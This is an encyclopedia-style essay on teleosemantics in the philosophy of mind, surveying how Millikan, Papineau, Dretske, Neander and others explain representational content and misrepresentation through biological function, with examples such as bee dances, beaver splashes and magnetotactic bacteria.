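# Teleosemantics: biological function as the source of representational content

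## What it takes for a state to be about something

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how thoughts, perceptions and signals get their meaning. According to these theories, a state inside an animal represents what it does because of the functions of the systems that produce and use it. A system's function is usually the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, preserved such systems. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published early versions in 1984, Fred Dretske followed in 1986, and Karen Neander defended another in a 2017 book.

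A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that Franz Brentano revived in 1874 and that has no special connection with intending to do something. Anything that has intentionality also has a physical side, called its vehicle. The vehicle of a spoken message is sound waves, and the vehicle of a belief is presumably some arrangement of neurons. The content is what is represented as being so or, in the case of a desire or a command, what is to be brought about. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains content through truth conditions, which divide the possible ways the world might be into those that would make a representation true and those that would not. The thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false if he didn't, whatever the neurons that carry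 it are like.

Aboutness does not seem to be an ordinary physical relation. If the sun shines on a garden, the sun and the garden both exist, but a child can love Santa Claus and hope to meet a unicorn. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that aboutness therefore cannot be a physical relation between a mental state and its object, since a physical relation holds only between things that exist. One reply is that thoughts of unicorns have parts that are about real things, such as horses and horns. This reply has well-known difficulties, and philosophers still dispute whether even some of the simplest representations could be about things that don't exist.

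Papineau grants that sentences mean what they do because people interpret them, but points out that this explains little. Interpreting a sentence involves having a thought, and that thought needs content too. If a further thought has to interpret that one, the explanation never ends. Some states must therefore have their content in their own right, which philosophers call original intentionality. Much of the philosophical tradition has located it in consciousness, because seeing a tree seems, from the inside, to present a tree. Papineau rejects this view, arguing that states with exactly the same conscious character could in principle have represented something else, or nothing. Defenders of the traditional view would deny that premise.

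A naturalistic theory of content may appeal to causes, correlations, structure and history, but not to meaning, interpretation or anyone's intentions, or it will assume what it set out to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the question of what gives a state any content at all (representational status) from the question of what gives it one particular content rather than another (content determination). Most of the debate has been about content determination, and it usually starts with cases of misrepresentation.

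### Why causes are not enough

Out of the corner of your eye, you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this case to distinguish three things. The vehicle is the state in your brain. The target, as Robert Cummins calls it, is what that state is aimed at on this occasion, which is the paper. The content is *cat*. You have misrepresented the paper because the target does not fit the content.

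On the simplest causal theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is what always causes R. Cats usually cause your cat-state, but this morning a piece of crumpled paper in the street caused it. The condition that always causes the state is therefore the presence of a cat or a piece of crumpled paper, and according to the theory, that is what the state represents. That condition was met this morning, so you made no mistake. The same thing happens with every other candidate for an error, because anything new that triggers the state becomes part of its truth conditions.

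Philosophers call this the error problem or, following Jerry Fodor, the disjunction problem, because the theory yields contents with an "or" in them where there should be none. Both names describe the same difficulty, since explaining how a state can be wrong requires specifying its content in a way that excludes some of its causes.

Weakening "always" to "usually" does not help much. Someone who lived on a windy street with a lot of litter and very few cats might have a cat-state that paper set off more often than cats did, but that would not make the state about paper. Appealing to information instead of causes does not help either. On Dretske's strict definition of what philosophers call natural information, one state indicates another only if the other actually obtains, so a false indication is impossible. A more promising repair lets content be fixed by a class of good situations, in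 which only the right things can cause the state. But the causal theorist cannot define these as the situations in which the perceiver gets things right, because that definition already relies on the notion of content. The theorist still lacks an independent standard that a state can fail to meet.

### What a heart is for

Biologists seem to have such a standard already. A heart pumps blood and makes a whooshing noise, but a physiologist will say that it is there to pump blood and that the noise is a by-product. Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of this idea in the 1970s. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Hearts cause both the pumping and the noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Such accounts are called "etiological", from the Greek for cause, because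 they define a thing's function by what explains why it exists.

Both halves of Wright's analysis have problems. A heart too diseased to pump does not have pumping among its consequences, so it seems not to have the function of pumping and therefore can't be failing at it. The other half counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a live pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current flow, so the analysis makes conducting electricity the function of the grip. Wright later conceded the point and added that the consequence must be some kind of benefit. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, also objects to Wright's use of "because". Wright refused to read it as "because things like X have done Z in the past", and he never explained how what hearts do now could be responsible for their being here now.

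Millikan's definition of function refers explicitly to the past. Roughly, an item has the function F if it was copied, directly or through intermediate copies, from earlier items that did F partly because of the properties they passed on, and if their doing F helped bring the present item into existence. An item can also derive its function from the device that made it, if that device has the function of bringing F about by making items of this kind. A chameleon's skin pattern has the function of concealment even if no ancestor had that pattern, because the mechanism that produces it has that function. Derived functions are important to a theory of thought because so many thoughts are new.

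Neander's 1991 definition is narrower and applies to physiology. An organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, through their own offspring or other relatives) and that caused selection of the genotype behind the organ. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks flippers are for flying, so later writers added that the selection should be recent.

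Neander aimed to make explicit what biologists mean by "function". Millikan instead offered a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, so it is no objection to her definition that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without having heard of natural selection. She has since called the argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless", and thinks it more worthwhile to ask which notions are clear and useful to biology and how they relate (Millikan 2021).

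The main rival notion comes from Cummins, who objected in *Functional analysis* (1975) that earlier writers had assumed, without defending it, that a function explains why its bearer is present. Cummins instead defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. Philosophers call this causal-role function, and it suits much of science, since researchers often explain what a complicated system can do by listing what its parts do. It also counts a wide range of effects as functions. Clouds, as Millikan observes, have the function of making rain if the system is the water cycle, though clouds are not for anything. The pressure waves that a heart generates, an example from *Rethinking Biological Functions*, can also count as a causal-role function, but they are not a function on a selected-effects account, since selection did not favour hearts for making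 them.

For a theory of content, the important difference between causal roles and selected functions concerns malfunction, the inability of an item to do what it has the function of doing. A part's causal role is something it does or at least can do, and Cummins accepts the consequence that whatever functions as a pump must be able to pump. A selected function depends on what earlier items of the type did, so a heart that can no longer pump because of disease still has the function of pumping, and a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin.

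Some on Cummins's side don't see a loss here, either because they think biology has no use for a notion of malfunction or because they define abnormal functioning as whatever is statistically unusual. Millikan answers the statistical proposal well by pointing out that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, yet attracting one is still its function. The example has no force against someone prepared to give up malfunction altogether.

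In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher of cognitive science Frances Egan doubts that a standard of correctness has to come from selection. She describes an adding device whose physical states are mapped to numbers. If it goes into the states for 57 and 43 and then into the state for 99, it has made a mistake, and we can say so without knowing anything about its history. She is right, once a mapping is in place. But someone who hopes to naturalise content will want to know what makes that mapping the right one for the device, apart from a theorist's decision to use it, and a history of selection is one candidate.

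### From function to content

The core proposal of teleosemantics is that the norms of content derive from the norms of function. Millikan compares a thought that is false, or that seems to be about something nonexistent, to a thing that never fulfils its purpose. Suppose you have your cat-state, through evolution or more probably learning, because it matched the presence of cats on past occasions and the match was useful. Paper can now trigger the state without becoming part of its content, because paper plays no part in explaining why you have the state. Versions of the theory differ on how the function determines which condition the state represents. Some start from how other systems use the state, and others from the information that the system producing it has the function of supplying.

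Having a function is not enough to make a state a representation. A heart has a function and can fail at it, but it is not about anything. A function may give a state a standard of correctness, but something else has to make that standard one of truth or accuracy. Millikan suggests that a representation stands between a producer, which generates it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Tyler Burge doubts that biological function can supply a norm of accuracy at all.

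Teleosemanticists use "norm" to mean a standard that an item can meet or miss. A statement about such a norm describes the item, much as a statement about a statistical norm describes a population. A tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping the wall of the gut, but this implies nothing about whether they ought to grip it or whether anyone should help them. This sense is weaker than the one in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), which calls functions normative in that "there is some sense in which items ought to perform their functions". Teleosemanticists choose the weaker sense deliberately, because David Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is", and a theory that built content out of real obligations would have to explain where in nature the obligations came from.

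### Being wrong and being broken

If content comes from function, it is tempting to conclude that every false representation is a malfunction. The cases come apart in both directions, as Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, shows with a flight of steps. There are twelve steps outside her house, an optical illusion makes her see ten, and she falls. Her eyes and brain are working exactly as they should, and she has misrepresented the steps. If arthritis had caused the fall, part of her body would have malfunctioned while she saw all twelve steps correctly. (Both can happen at once, as when sudden neural damage produces double vision.)

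John Haugeland argues that a biological theory cannot respect this distinction. He imagines birds that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and that avoid yellow ones. A healthy bird in good light rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly. Haugeland sees no biological ground for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response can mean only what normally elicits it in normal birds, which is the color yellow.

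Toribio replies that the bird does make a mistake, since its kind uses yellow as a sign of poison and this time the sign is misleading. Her reply needs a distinction between failing to perform a function and being unable to perform it. A sound heart may fail to pump enough blood because it is under extreme pressure. Likewise, a state may fail to match the condition its function requires even when every part of the animal works properly, so misrepresentation does not require malfunction. Whether Haugeland's bird misrepresents the butterfly depends on the content of its state. The bird is wrong if the content is *poisonous* but right if it is *yellow*, though it misses a meal either way. Toribio herself thinks this still leaves out the kind of error for which a thinker is answerable, as when a man who has been told the relative sizes of three cities draws the wrong conclusion about them.

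A healthy animal can therefore be wrong, and nothing so far limits how often. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm on the slightest pretext, so that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of the calls. (He does not claim that real vervets behave this way.) Looking up needlessly does a monkey little harm, while missing an eagle may kill it, so selection could favour the habit. On Papineau's account the call would still mean *eagle*, because looking up helps only when there is an eagle. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this ability to explain unreliable representation among the advantages of such theories. Yet if tracking a condition means occurring when it holds and not otherwise, a call that is nearly always false tracks eagles poorly. But the call could hardly have acquired its function if it had never coincided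 with an eagle. This leaves open whether content that comes from function implies that representations track real conditions, or only that matching those conditions helped often enough in the past.

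## Content from use: Millikan and Papineau

A call that is usually false can mean *eagle* only if something in its history links it specifically to eagles. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau argue that this link comes from the call's use, because other animals responded to it in a certain way and the response was beneficial when there was an eagle. Millikan set out her theory, often called biosemantics, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and more briefly in the essay "Biosemantics" (1989). Papineau's related theory starts from desires.

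### The beaver's splash

A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. In Millikan's terms, the first beaver is the producer of a representation and the others are its consumers. In perception, the producer and consumer are parts of a single animal, such as its sensory and motor systems. Either way, natural selection or individual learning must have designed the two to cooperate. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, a reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, Millikan (2021) writes that each normally performs its own function only if the other does too.

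To work out what the splash means, Millikan begins with the function of the consumers' response (diving), which is to escape danger. She then considers the occasions when ancestral beavers dived at a splash and gained the benefit that explains why beavers still respond this way. She looks for the relation between the splashes and the world that helps to explain that benefit. Presumably, there was danger near the splash at the time, since beavers that dived when there was no danger wasted energy. The splash therefore represents danger at that place and time.

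Millikan calls danger a Normal condition for the success of the dive. A Normal condition for performing a function is one that helps explain how things of a given kind performed it on the past occasions that led to their preservation or spread. She capitalizes the word because she does not mean "usual". The presence of an ovum is a Normal condition for a sperm to do its job, although very few sperm ever get near one. An item performs its function in the Normal way when it succeeds in the same way its ancestors did on those past occasions.

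Millikan also holds that no representation has its content alone. It belongs to a set, and one rule, which she calls a mapping rule, assigns a content to every member of the set. Even the beaver's splash belongs to one, since the full signal consists of the splash together with its place and time:

splash at place *l* and time *t* → danger at place *l* and time *t*

If the splash comes from further upstream, the danger it represents is further upstream too. Changes in the signal correspond to changes in what it represents, and Millikan calls this correspondence an isomorphism or homomorphism. Similarly, if you replace "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence, the new sentence represents the corresponding state of affairs with Ginger in Fred's place.

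### The honeybee's dance and new signals

Honeybees have a richer set of signals. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that includes a "waggle run", and the length and direction of the run vary with where the nectar is. The worker bees that follow the dance are the consumers, and the length and direction of the run Normally determine how far they fly and which way. Their flights serve to bring back food, and what explains their ancestors' success is that there was nectar where the dances directed them. The rule for a given species therefore looks like this:

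run of length *x* and direction *y*, at place *l* and time *t* → nectar at distance *d* and in direction *r* from *l*, at time *t*

Here *d* depends on *x*, and *r* depends on *y*, in the same way for every dance.

Suppose that each second of waggling stands for one kilometre. A bee that waggles for 1.37 seconds in a particular direction to report a flowerbed planted last month may be performing a dance that no bee has performed before. No ancestor benefited from that exact dance, so it may seem to have no selected function and therefore no content.

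Millikan answers with an example about calluses. One identical twin plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand. The other plays the clarinet and has a callus on the right thumb. The calluses protect different places, and the twins' ancestors need not have had calluses in either pattern. But every callus has the function of protecting whatever lies just under it, as ancestral calluses did. When we describe the function in this relational way, it is the same wherever the callus forms.

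The new dance works the same way. Bees have long benefited from their dances because nectar stood in a fixed relation to them, and that relation gives a location for this dance too. Millikan writes that a truth condition "has nothing whatever to do with the particular case". It depends on the rule that explains the past successes. If the flowerbed has died, the rule still gives the dance a content, and the dance is false.

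This is a good account of how a signalling system can be productive, meaning that it can supply contents for signals that nobody has sent before. It is much harder to apply to human beliefs. Millikan thinks that explaining their contents means going back at least to the evolution of our capacity to form concepts, and she admits that not much is known about how concepts normally develop. We can write down the rule for the bee's dance, but we have at most a reason to expect that there is a rule for a belief about inflation.

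### Luck and background conditions

Bees sometimes find food by accident after following a false dance. There may be no nectar at the spot the dance indicates but some along the way. A strong wind may blow the bees off course into a patch of flowers, or the spot may contain a bee trap whose owner carries them to a good source of nectar. The dance would still be false even if a few of their ancestors had been lucky in the same way, because Millikan is looking for the one explanation that covers most past successes. Papineau treats a similar case in the same way. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool halfway there. The monkey's thirst-quenching mechanism has achieved its end, but the belief has not served its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

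Background conditions are a more serious problem because past successes did depend on them. Bees can collect nectar only if the weather is moderate, the air is clean enough, the sun is not in eclipse and no bee-eater is waiting on the route. These are all Normal conditions for the dance to perform its function, so a teleosemantic account must explain why the dance doesn't also mean that the air is clean.

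Millikan replies that the dance does not map the air, because the dancers cannot vary their dances with its purity and the bees that follow could not use such a variation. She gives the same reply to the charge that a frog's signal would have to mean food that is uninfected and has no crow nearby, since the frog's eyes pick up nothing that carries this information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another solution, proposed by Nicholas Shea and other interpreters, which counts only the conditions specific to the signal. Animals need oxygen, and have it, whether or not anyone is signalling, so it is not part of what any signal represents.

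Either answer keeps oxygen out of the content, but Millikan's relies on the producer's abilities. Many philosophers call her view a "consumer theory", meaning that the producer has to exist but the consumer alone determines the content. Passages in her early work, especially "Biosemantics", do suggest this. Millikan rejects the label, saying that "Biosemantics" left the producer's role in the background because its main task was to separate her theory from causal and informational ones, and that her 1984 book had made that role plain. I think she is right, at least about the theory as she now defends it, because a theory that ignored the producer could not support her reply about the clean air.

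Millikan's later work gives the producer an even larger role. In a 2017 book she argues that representations always carry natural information about their contents when their producers work Normally. Her view still differs from Dretske's. As Metapsychology's review of her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning* explains, she denies that producers have the purpose of making natural signs, though they do make such signs when they do their work by their normal mechanisms. Whether the original theory needs an extra clause about information remains unsettled.

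Peacocke's own objection concerns beliefs whose truth reaches beyond anything that could affect the believer. Someone can have a belief about all stars, for example, even though some stars may be too far away ever to make a difference to that person. Peacocke asks why, if content comes from usefulness, the belief isn't only about the stars that can make a difference. Millikan replies that no belief-forming system could adjust its beliefs according to which of their consequences would later affect the believer. The rule for beliefs about *all* things of some kind comes instead from everyday cases, such as the belief that all the cookies have been eaten, where every cookie matters to whoever wants one. This reply depends on what Millikan calls a simplifying assumption, that we have special mechanisms for forming such general beliefs.

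### Describing and directing

Desires and commands have contents too, but they are satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) illustrates the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the fault lies with the bag when it is a shopping list and with the list when it is an inventory.

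The shopping list is a directive representation. Its function is to guide its user to bring about a certain condition, and that condition is its content. The inventory is descriptive. The content of a descriptive representation is the condition that must hold for its consumers to succeed, in the way they were designed to, by letting it guide them. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry in that way only if the umbrella is there. Pierre Jacob, in *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery*, describes this as a division of labour in which the producer of a description has the job of matching the sign to the world, while the consumer of a directive has the job of matching the world to the sign.

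A desire can have the function of bringing about its own satisfaction even if it has little chance of doing so. Millikan allows that the great majority of our desires may go unsatisfied. Someone may want to square the circle, which is impossible, or want rain tomorrow, which the desire does nothing to bring about. Millikan claims only that the systems that form and use desires spread because some desires led to their own fulfilment, and that this benefited the animals that had them.

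Millikan thinks the simplest representations describe and direct at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the same call both describes food as being there and directs them to come and eat. The call leads the chicks straight to the food, so they need not form a belief about it, consult their desire to eat and infer that they should go over. The bee's dance likewise represents both where the nectar is and where to fly.

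Millikan thinks such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives. To use a pure description, an animal must combine it with a goal, and to use a pure directive, it must combine it with facts about how to reach the goal, so it needs some capacity for inference before it can use either kind separately. She suspects that human intentions also both describe and direct, because an intention guides what a person does and represents the person's future, so that they can plan around it.

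It is harder to say where directive content begins. Since consumers always do something with a description, critics have argued that Millikan's definitions turn every description into a directive. Her best defence is the point about inference, that the belief about the umbrella calls for no particular action until it combines with a desire. Ward (2026) wants a stricter test, on which a directive state must help to bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. This helps to explain how a system can reach the same outcome when conditions vary. A signal that only sets off one fixed response would seem to fail this test, and the beaver's splash may be such a signal.

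### Papineau's route through desires

In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) explains the contents of desires first and then uses them to explain the contents of beliefs. On his account, a desire's content is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. It has this purpose because some process of selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, for producing that effect. The process may have been natural selection, in which case the effect helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or learning, in which case the effect rewarded us more recently.

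The truth condition of a belief is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it combines with. Suppose you want food, and this desire combines with a certain belief to make you go to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so that is what you believe.

But a desire has many effects. The desire for food leads you to move your arms, eat, absorb nutrients and, with luck, leave more descendants. Papineau answers that each part of a biological system has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level of analysis where it appears as a single component. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If oxygen fails to circulate because the lungs are not working, the heart has still performed its function. In the same way, a desire for water has performed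 its function once the water is in your body, even if a stomach disorder keeps you from benefiting from it. This rules out *more descendants* as the content of the desire for food. Philosophers still dispute whether this leaves exactly one candidate.

A further problem with the formula for beliefs is that nobody acts on one belief at a time. You went to the fridge because you also had beliefs about where the fridge was, where you were and what your body could do. Papineau therefore applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs first, then works out the truth condition of a single belief by comparing the sets it belongs to. Your belief about the food might combine with beliefs about the layout of your kitchen on one occasion, and with beliefs about a friend who is willing to fetch things on another. In both cases, it contributes the same condition for success, namely that there is food in the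 fridge.

Even if this works, the truth of every belief in the set does not guarantee success. You also need gravity and enough oxygen, and you may have no beliefs about either. If the laws of nature are indeterministic, perhaps nothing guarantees success. This is the oxygen problem again, and it is harder to answer here. Millikan can exclude oxygen because our belief-forming systems don't vary our beliefs about the fridge with oxygen levels, but a formula stated only in terms of satisfying desires gives us no comparable reason to exclude it. Simon Blackburn and Bence Nanay have each proposed a repair, but neither has settled the matter.

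Novel desires are a problem for the first half of the theory. Suppose John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Selection cannot have favoured that desire for its effects, since nobody had it before. Other desires have a longer history but the wrong kind of effects. A desire to commit suicide does not exist because past suicides enhanced fitness or brought a reward, and a desire to change the past cannot bring about its own satisfaction.

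Papineau could reply that desires are made up of concepts. On this account, basic desires and beliefs get their contents from selection, and the concepts in them get theirs from what they contribute to those desires and beliefs. A thinker can then recombine the concepts into desires that selection never favoured. Papineau makes a similar argument about beliefs. The reply is promising, but it is incomplete until someone shows in detail how concepts get their contents from whole desires and beliefs.

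Millikan can approach the same cases through derived functions. She gives the systems that make and use desires two jobs: to form desires whose fulfilment would do us good and then, in favourable circumstances, to move us to fulfil them. A desire to climb Mount Everest backward can get a function from these systems even if nobody has had it before. A desire to commit suicide would be a failure at the first job, but it could still have the function of guiding action under the second. Derived functions therefore help explain how a new desire can have a function, but we still need a mapping rule to determine which function it has.

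Papineau originally doubted that animals without beliefs and desires had states with determinate contents. His 2016 account drops this restriction and treats the desire-first theory as a special case. Suppose a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end *E* responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*. Let *C* be the condition that ensures that *B* leads to *E*. The producer then has the function of making *R* when *C* holds, and *R* represents *C*. Desires count as consumers with ends of their own, and so do parts of the visual system that build representations of whole objects from signals about edges. The account also stops the regress of interpretation, because a consumer interprets a signal by acting in a way that suits a condition, without needing a further thought about it.

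### What past success implies about tracking

On either theory, a representation may usually be false, like the vervets' eagle call, and need never have guaranteed what it represents. But some tracking in the past is necessary. For Millikan, a producer can have the function of making accurate maps only if its ancestors had some systematic way of making them and sometimes succeeded. Dances must have varied with the position of nectar under some past conditions, but bees need not live in those conditions now. If a disease scrambled every honeybee's dance tomorrow, most dances would be false, but they would still mean what they mean today, at least until selection or learning established a new rule. So knowing that a dance represents nectar two kilometres to the north does not tell us how likely we are to find any there.

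Sentences in a public language may need to be true more often. Millikan points out that nobody could learn to understand a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false. Hearers keep forming beliefs from sentences by the usual rules because doing so has given them useful knowledge often enough. This limits how many false sentences a language can survive, but any particular sentence may still be false.

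## Content from information: Dretske, Neander and Shea

Millikan and Papineau explain what a state represents by how other systems use it. Another tradition starts with what makes the state occur. Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a tree trunk indicate growth, whether or not anyone notices. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents something when it has the function of indicating it. Karen Neander later reformulated the proposal in terms of causes, and Nicholas Shea has combined the information a state carries with how the state is used.

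### Dretske on indication

Dretske gave indication a strict definition. A state of type R indicates that a condition C holds if and only if

(i) C does hold, and

(ii) P(C | R) = 1, given certain channel conditions.

Clause (ii) means that, once R has occurred, the probability of C is one. Channel conditions are background facts that must stay fixed for the signal to get through. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if the wiring is sound. Dretske's original 1981 definition also mentioned background knowledge, but knowledge already has content, so he could not keep it in a theory meant to explain content.

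Although nothing can indicate falsely on this definition, things can fail to perform their functions. In 1986 Dretske suggested that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If blowing paper sets off a state that has the function of indicating cats, the state fails to perform that function, and so it misrepresents. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that newer theories based on information alone still don't fully solve the problem of error, which suggests that Dretske was right to bring in functions.

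But it is hard to see how anything could acquire the function of indicating in such a strict sense. Selection favours a state for something that earlier states of its type did. Suppose a rabbit's ancestors survived because a certain internal state often occurred when a fox was near. Wind in the grass sometimes caused the state too, so the probability of a fox, given the state, was less than one. Those earlier states therefore did not indicate foxes by Dretske's definition, so selection cannot have favoured them for indicating foxes.

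Dretske could count still air as a channel condition, but he would then need to identify channel conditions without defining them as the conditions in which the state is right. The simple causal theory had the same problem with its "good situations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Millikan needs no such list because her theory requires no guarantee. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to join correlation to function fails, though he thinks the way it fails points toward a better theory.

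### The bacteria and the magnet

A different difficulty occupied Dretske most. Some ocean bacteria need surroundings without oxygen, and tiny internal magnets called magnetosomes help them find such places. The Earth's magnetic field lines slope, so bacteria that swim along them travel down toward the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains. The mud contains relatively little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upward instead, and they die.

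Dretske decided that he could not count this as a clear natural case of misrepresentation, because the magnetosome's function can be described in two ways. If its function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, the bar magnet has made it represent them where there are none. But the magnetosome can indicate oxygen-free conditions only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so if selection favoured it for indicating the conditions, selection also favoured it for indicating the field. If its function is to indicate the field's direction, it has worked perfectly, because the bar magnet really does change the local field, and the signal that led the bacterium to its death was accurate.

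Philosophers now call this the problem of distal content. A distal condition is out in the world, and a proximal one is close to the sense organ. When you see a chair across the room, your visual state depends on the light at your retina, but you see the chair, which is why you walk over and sit on it. Any theory that ties content to a state's causes or correlations has to explain why the content is the chair and not the light. Millikan's theory has less trouble here, because a frog gets its nourishment from the fly and not from the light on its retina.

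Adding a second sense doesn't solve the problem. If the bacterium could also detect the dark, its state would no longer indicate the magnetic field in particular, but it might still have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*. Dretske's answer was to look at animals that learn. Garson illustrates this answer in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound and can learn to detect one by smell. At any moment only certain stimuli will trigger the rat's snake-state, but the rat can always learn new ones. Only the snake stays the same as these stimuli change, so Dretske takes the state's function to be indicating the snake.

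Barry Loewer disputed this answer in 1987, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. One objection is that a rat's capacity to learn is finite, so there may be a complete and fixed list of all the stimuli it could ever come to associate with snakes. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that the appeal to learning does not show that misrepresentation is possible.

Garson defends Dretske by pointing out that content is supposed to follow function. No mechanism shared by the whole species has the function of responding to one particular list of stimuli. The rats share a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli their learning recruits. This rules out a list of stimuli as the content, but "whatever stimuli their learning recruits" still describes something at the sense organs. Garson needs a further reason to conclude that the content is the snake, perhaps that learning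 recruits those stimuli because they are signs of snakes.

Even if the answer works, it applies only to animals that learn in this way. Innate perceptual systems would not have determinate contents, which is hard to accept if a newborn animal can see. By 1988 Dretske seems to have stopped requiring learning for content in general, though he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. That left him without an account of how innate perception could be about distal things.

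### Neander's response functions

Neander's theory, which she defended at length in her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, is meant to explain distal content without appealing to learning. She applies it only to sensory and perceptual states, and leaves beliefs and desires for later.

Neander first had to answer a puzzle about functions. If a thing's function is an effect for which selection favoured it, a state cannot have the function of being caused by something, because its cause is not one of its effects. She replies that a system can have the function of doing one thing in response to another, which she calls a response function. Melatonin makes many animals sleepy, and they do better if they produce it as the light fades than if they produce it at dawn or at random. Selection can therefore favour a system because it produces melatonin in response to fading light.

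In *A Mark of the Mental*, a review of the book, Martinez points out that Millikan described functions of this kind in 1984. Her example is a chameleon that changes colour in response to whatever it is sitting on. He adds that the response function belongs to the system that makes the state. Melatonin, for example, has the function of causing sleepiness, but it doesn't follow that it has the function of carrying information about the time of day. Neander and Millikan therefore agree about which functions exist but disagree about which of them fix content.

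Neander's full definition has two clauses. Let R be a perceptual state that a system S produces, C a distal condition, and Q a more proximal one. R has the content *C is present*, and not *Q is present*, if:

1. selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs; and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing Rs in response to Qs, it did so because responding to Qs was a means to responding to Cs, and not the other way round.

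The first clause is about causes. If selection favoured the visual system for entering a certain state when red things caused it to, that state represents red. Neander holds that such causing is sensitive to particular properties, and Balthazar sets out Neander's test for this in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. Suppose a ripe, red tomato causes the state. The state would still have occurred if the tomato had been red but unripe, but not if it had been ripe but not red, so the system is responding to the tomato's redness and not to its ripeness.

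Neander also holds that an event carries information about whatever causes it. She doesn't require probabilities of one, because red things can sometimes cause a state that other things cause at other times.

The second clause is Neander's solution to the problem of distal content. When you see a cow, light from the cow causes your visual state, and selection favoured your visual system for responding to both. But the system responds to the cow by responding to the light, not the otherway round. Because of this asymmetry, the state represents the cow, or its visible features, rather than the light.

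### Objections to Neander

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the second clause is consistent with the idea behind the first. The first clause ties content to what a system responds to, while the second excludes some of those things because responding to them is only a means to something else. The clauses would clearly conflict if the second could bring back contents that the first had excluded. For example, animals often respond to how things look as a means of getting food, but Neander denies that simple perceptual states represent food. Martinez explains that Neander intends the second clause to apply only to candidates that have already passed the first.

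Peter Schulte thinks the clauses are consistent but give the wrong results. Imagine an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that snap at it only when it is red. Selection favoured this habit because toads need potassium. The potassium causes the redness, which causes the toad's visual state, so the toad responds to potassium by responding to red. Neander's definition then seems to imply that the state represents potassium, but she holds that perceptual states represent the visible surfaces of things. She could accept this toad as an exception, but Schulte argues there may be real cases like it, especially in smell.

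E. J. Green and Todd Ganson object to the requirement that contents be causes. Green notes that you see a ball move from one region into the next, but Neander's account of causes seems to imply that you represent something in the first region and then something in the second. Ganson points out that visual systems use some cues that are statistically but not causally related to an object's distance. Neander seems unable to explain how a state that depends on these cues can represent distance. Similarly, lack of oxygen in the mud does not make the magnetic field slope, so if Neander's theory applied to the bacteria, their magnetosomes could represent only the field.

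An obvious repair is to replace causation with covariation, so that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of varying with. The repair would let in distance, but a state varies with a great many things, and more often than not with the proximal ones most closely. Martinez makes a related point with a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. If an object O affects a neural state R only by way of the light L, then

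I(O; R) ≤ I(L; R),

where I measures how much one variable tells us about another. The state can never carry more information about the object than about the light. Neander escapes this result because she means causation by "information", and Martinez suggests that she would do better to call her theory causal. He also warns that people's judgements about which property did the causing depend on context, and that contents on her theory can be no more determinate than those judgements.

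### Perceptual constancy and the case of colour

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps the core of Neander's theory but offers a new solution to the problem of distal content. The solution relies on perceptual constancies, which let an animal register a stable feature of an object while the stimulation of its senses changes. A sheet of paper, for example, looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. Similarly, certain cells in a toad's brain respond to an object one centimetre high whether it is far away and its retinal image is two degrees high, or close and its image is thirty-two degrees high. Schulte argues that, because no single retinal pattern is present every time, the object is the only normal cause of the cells' activity.

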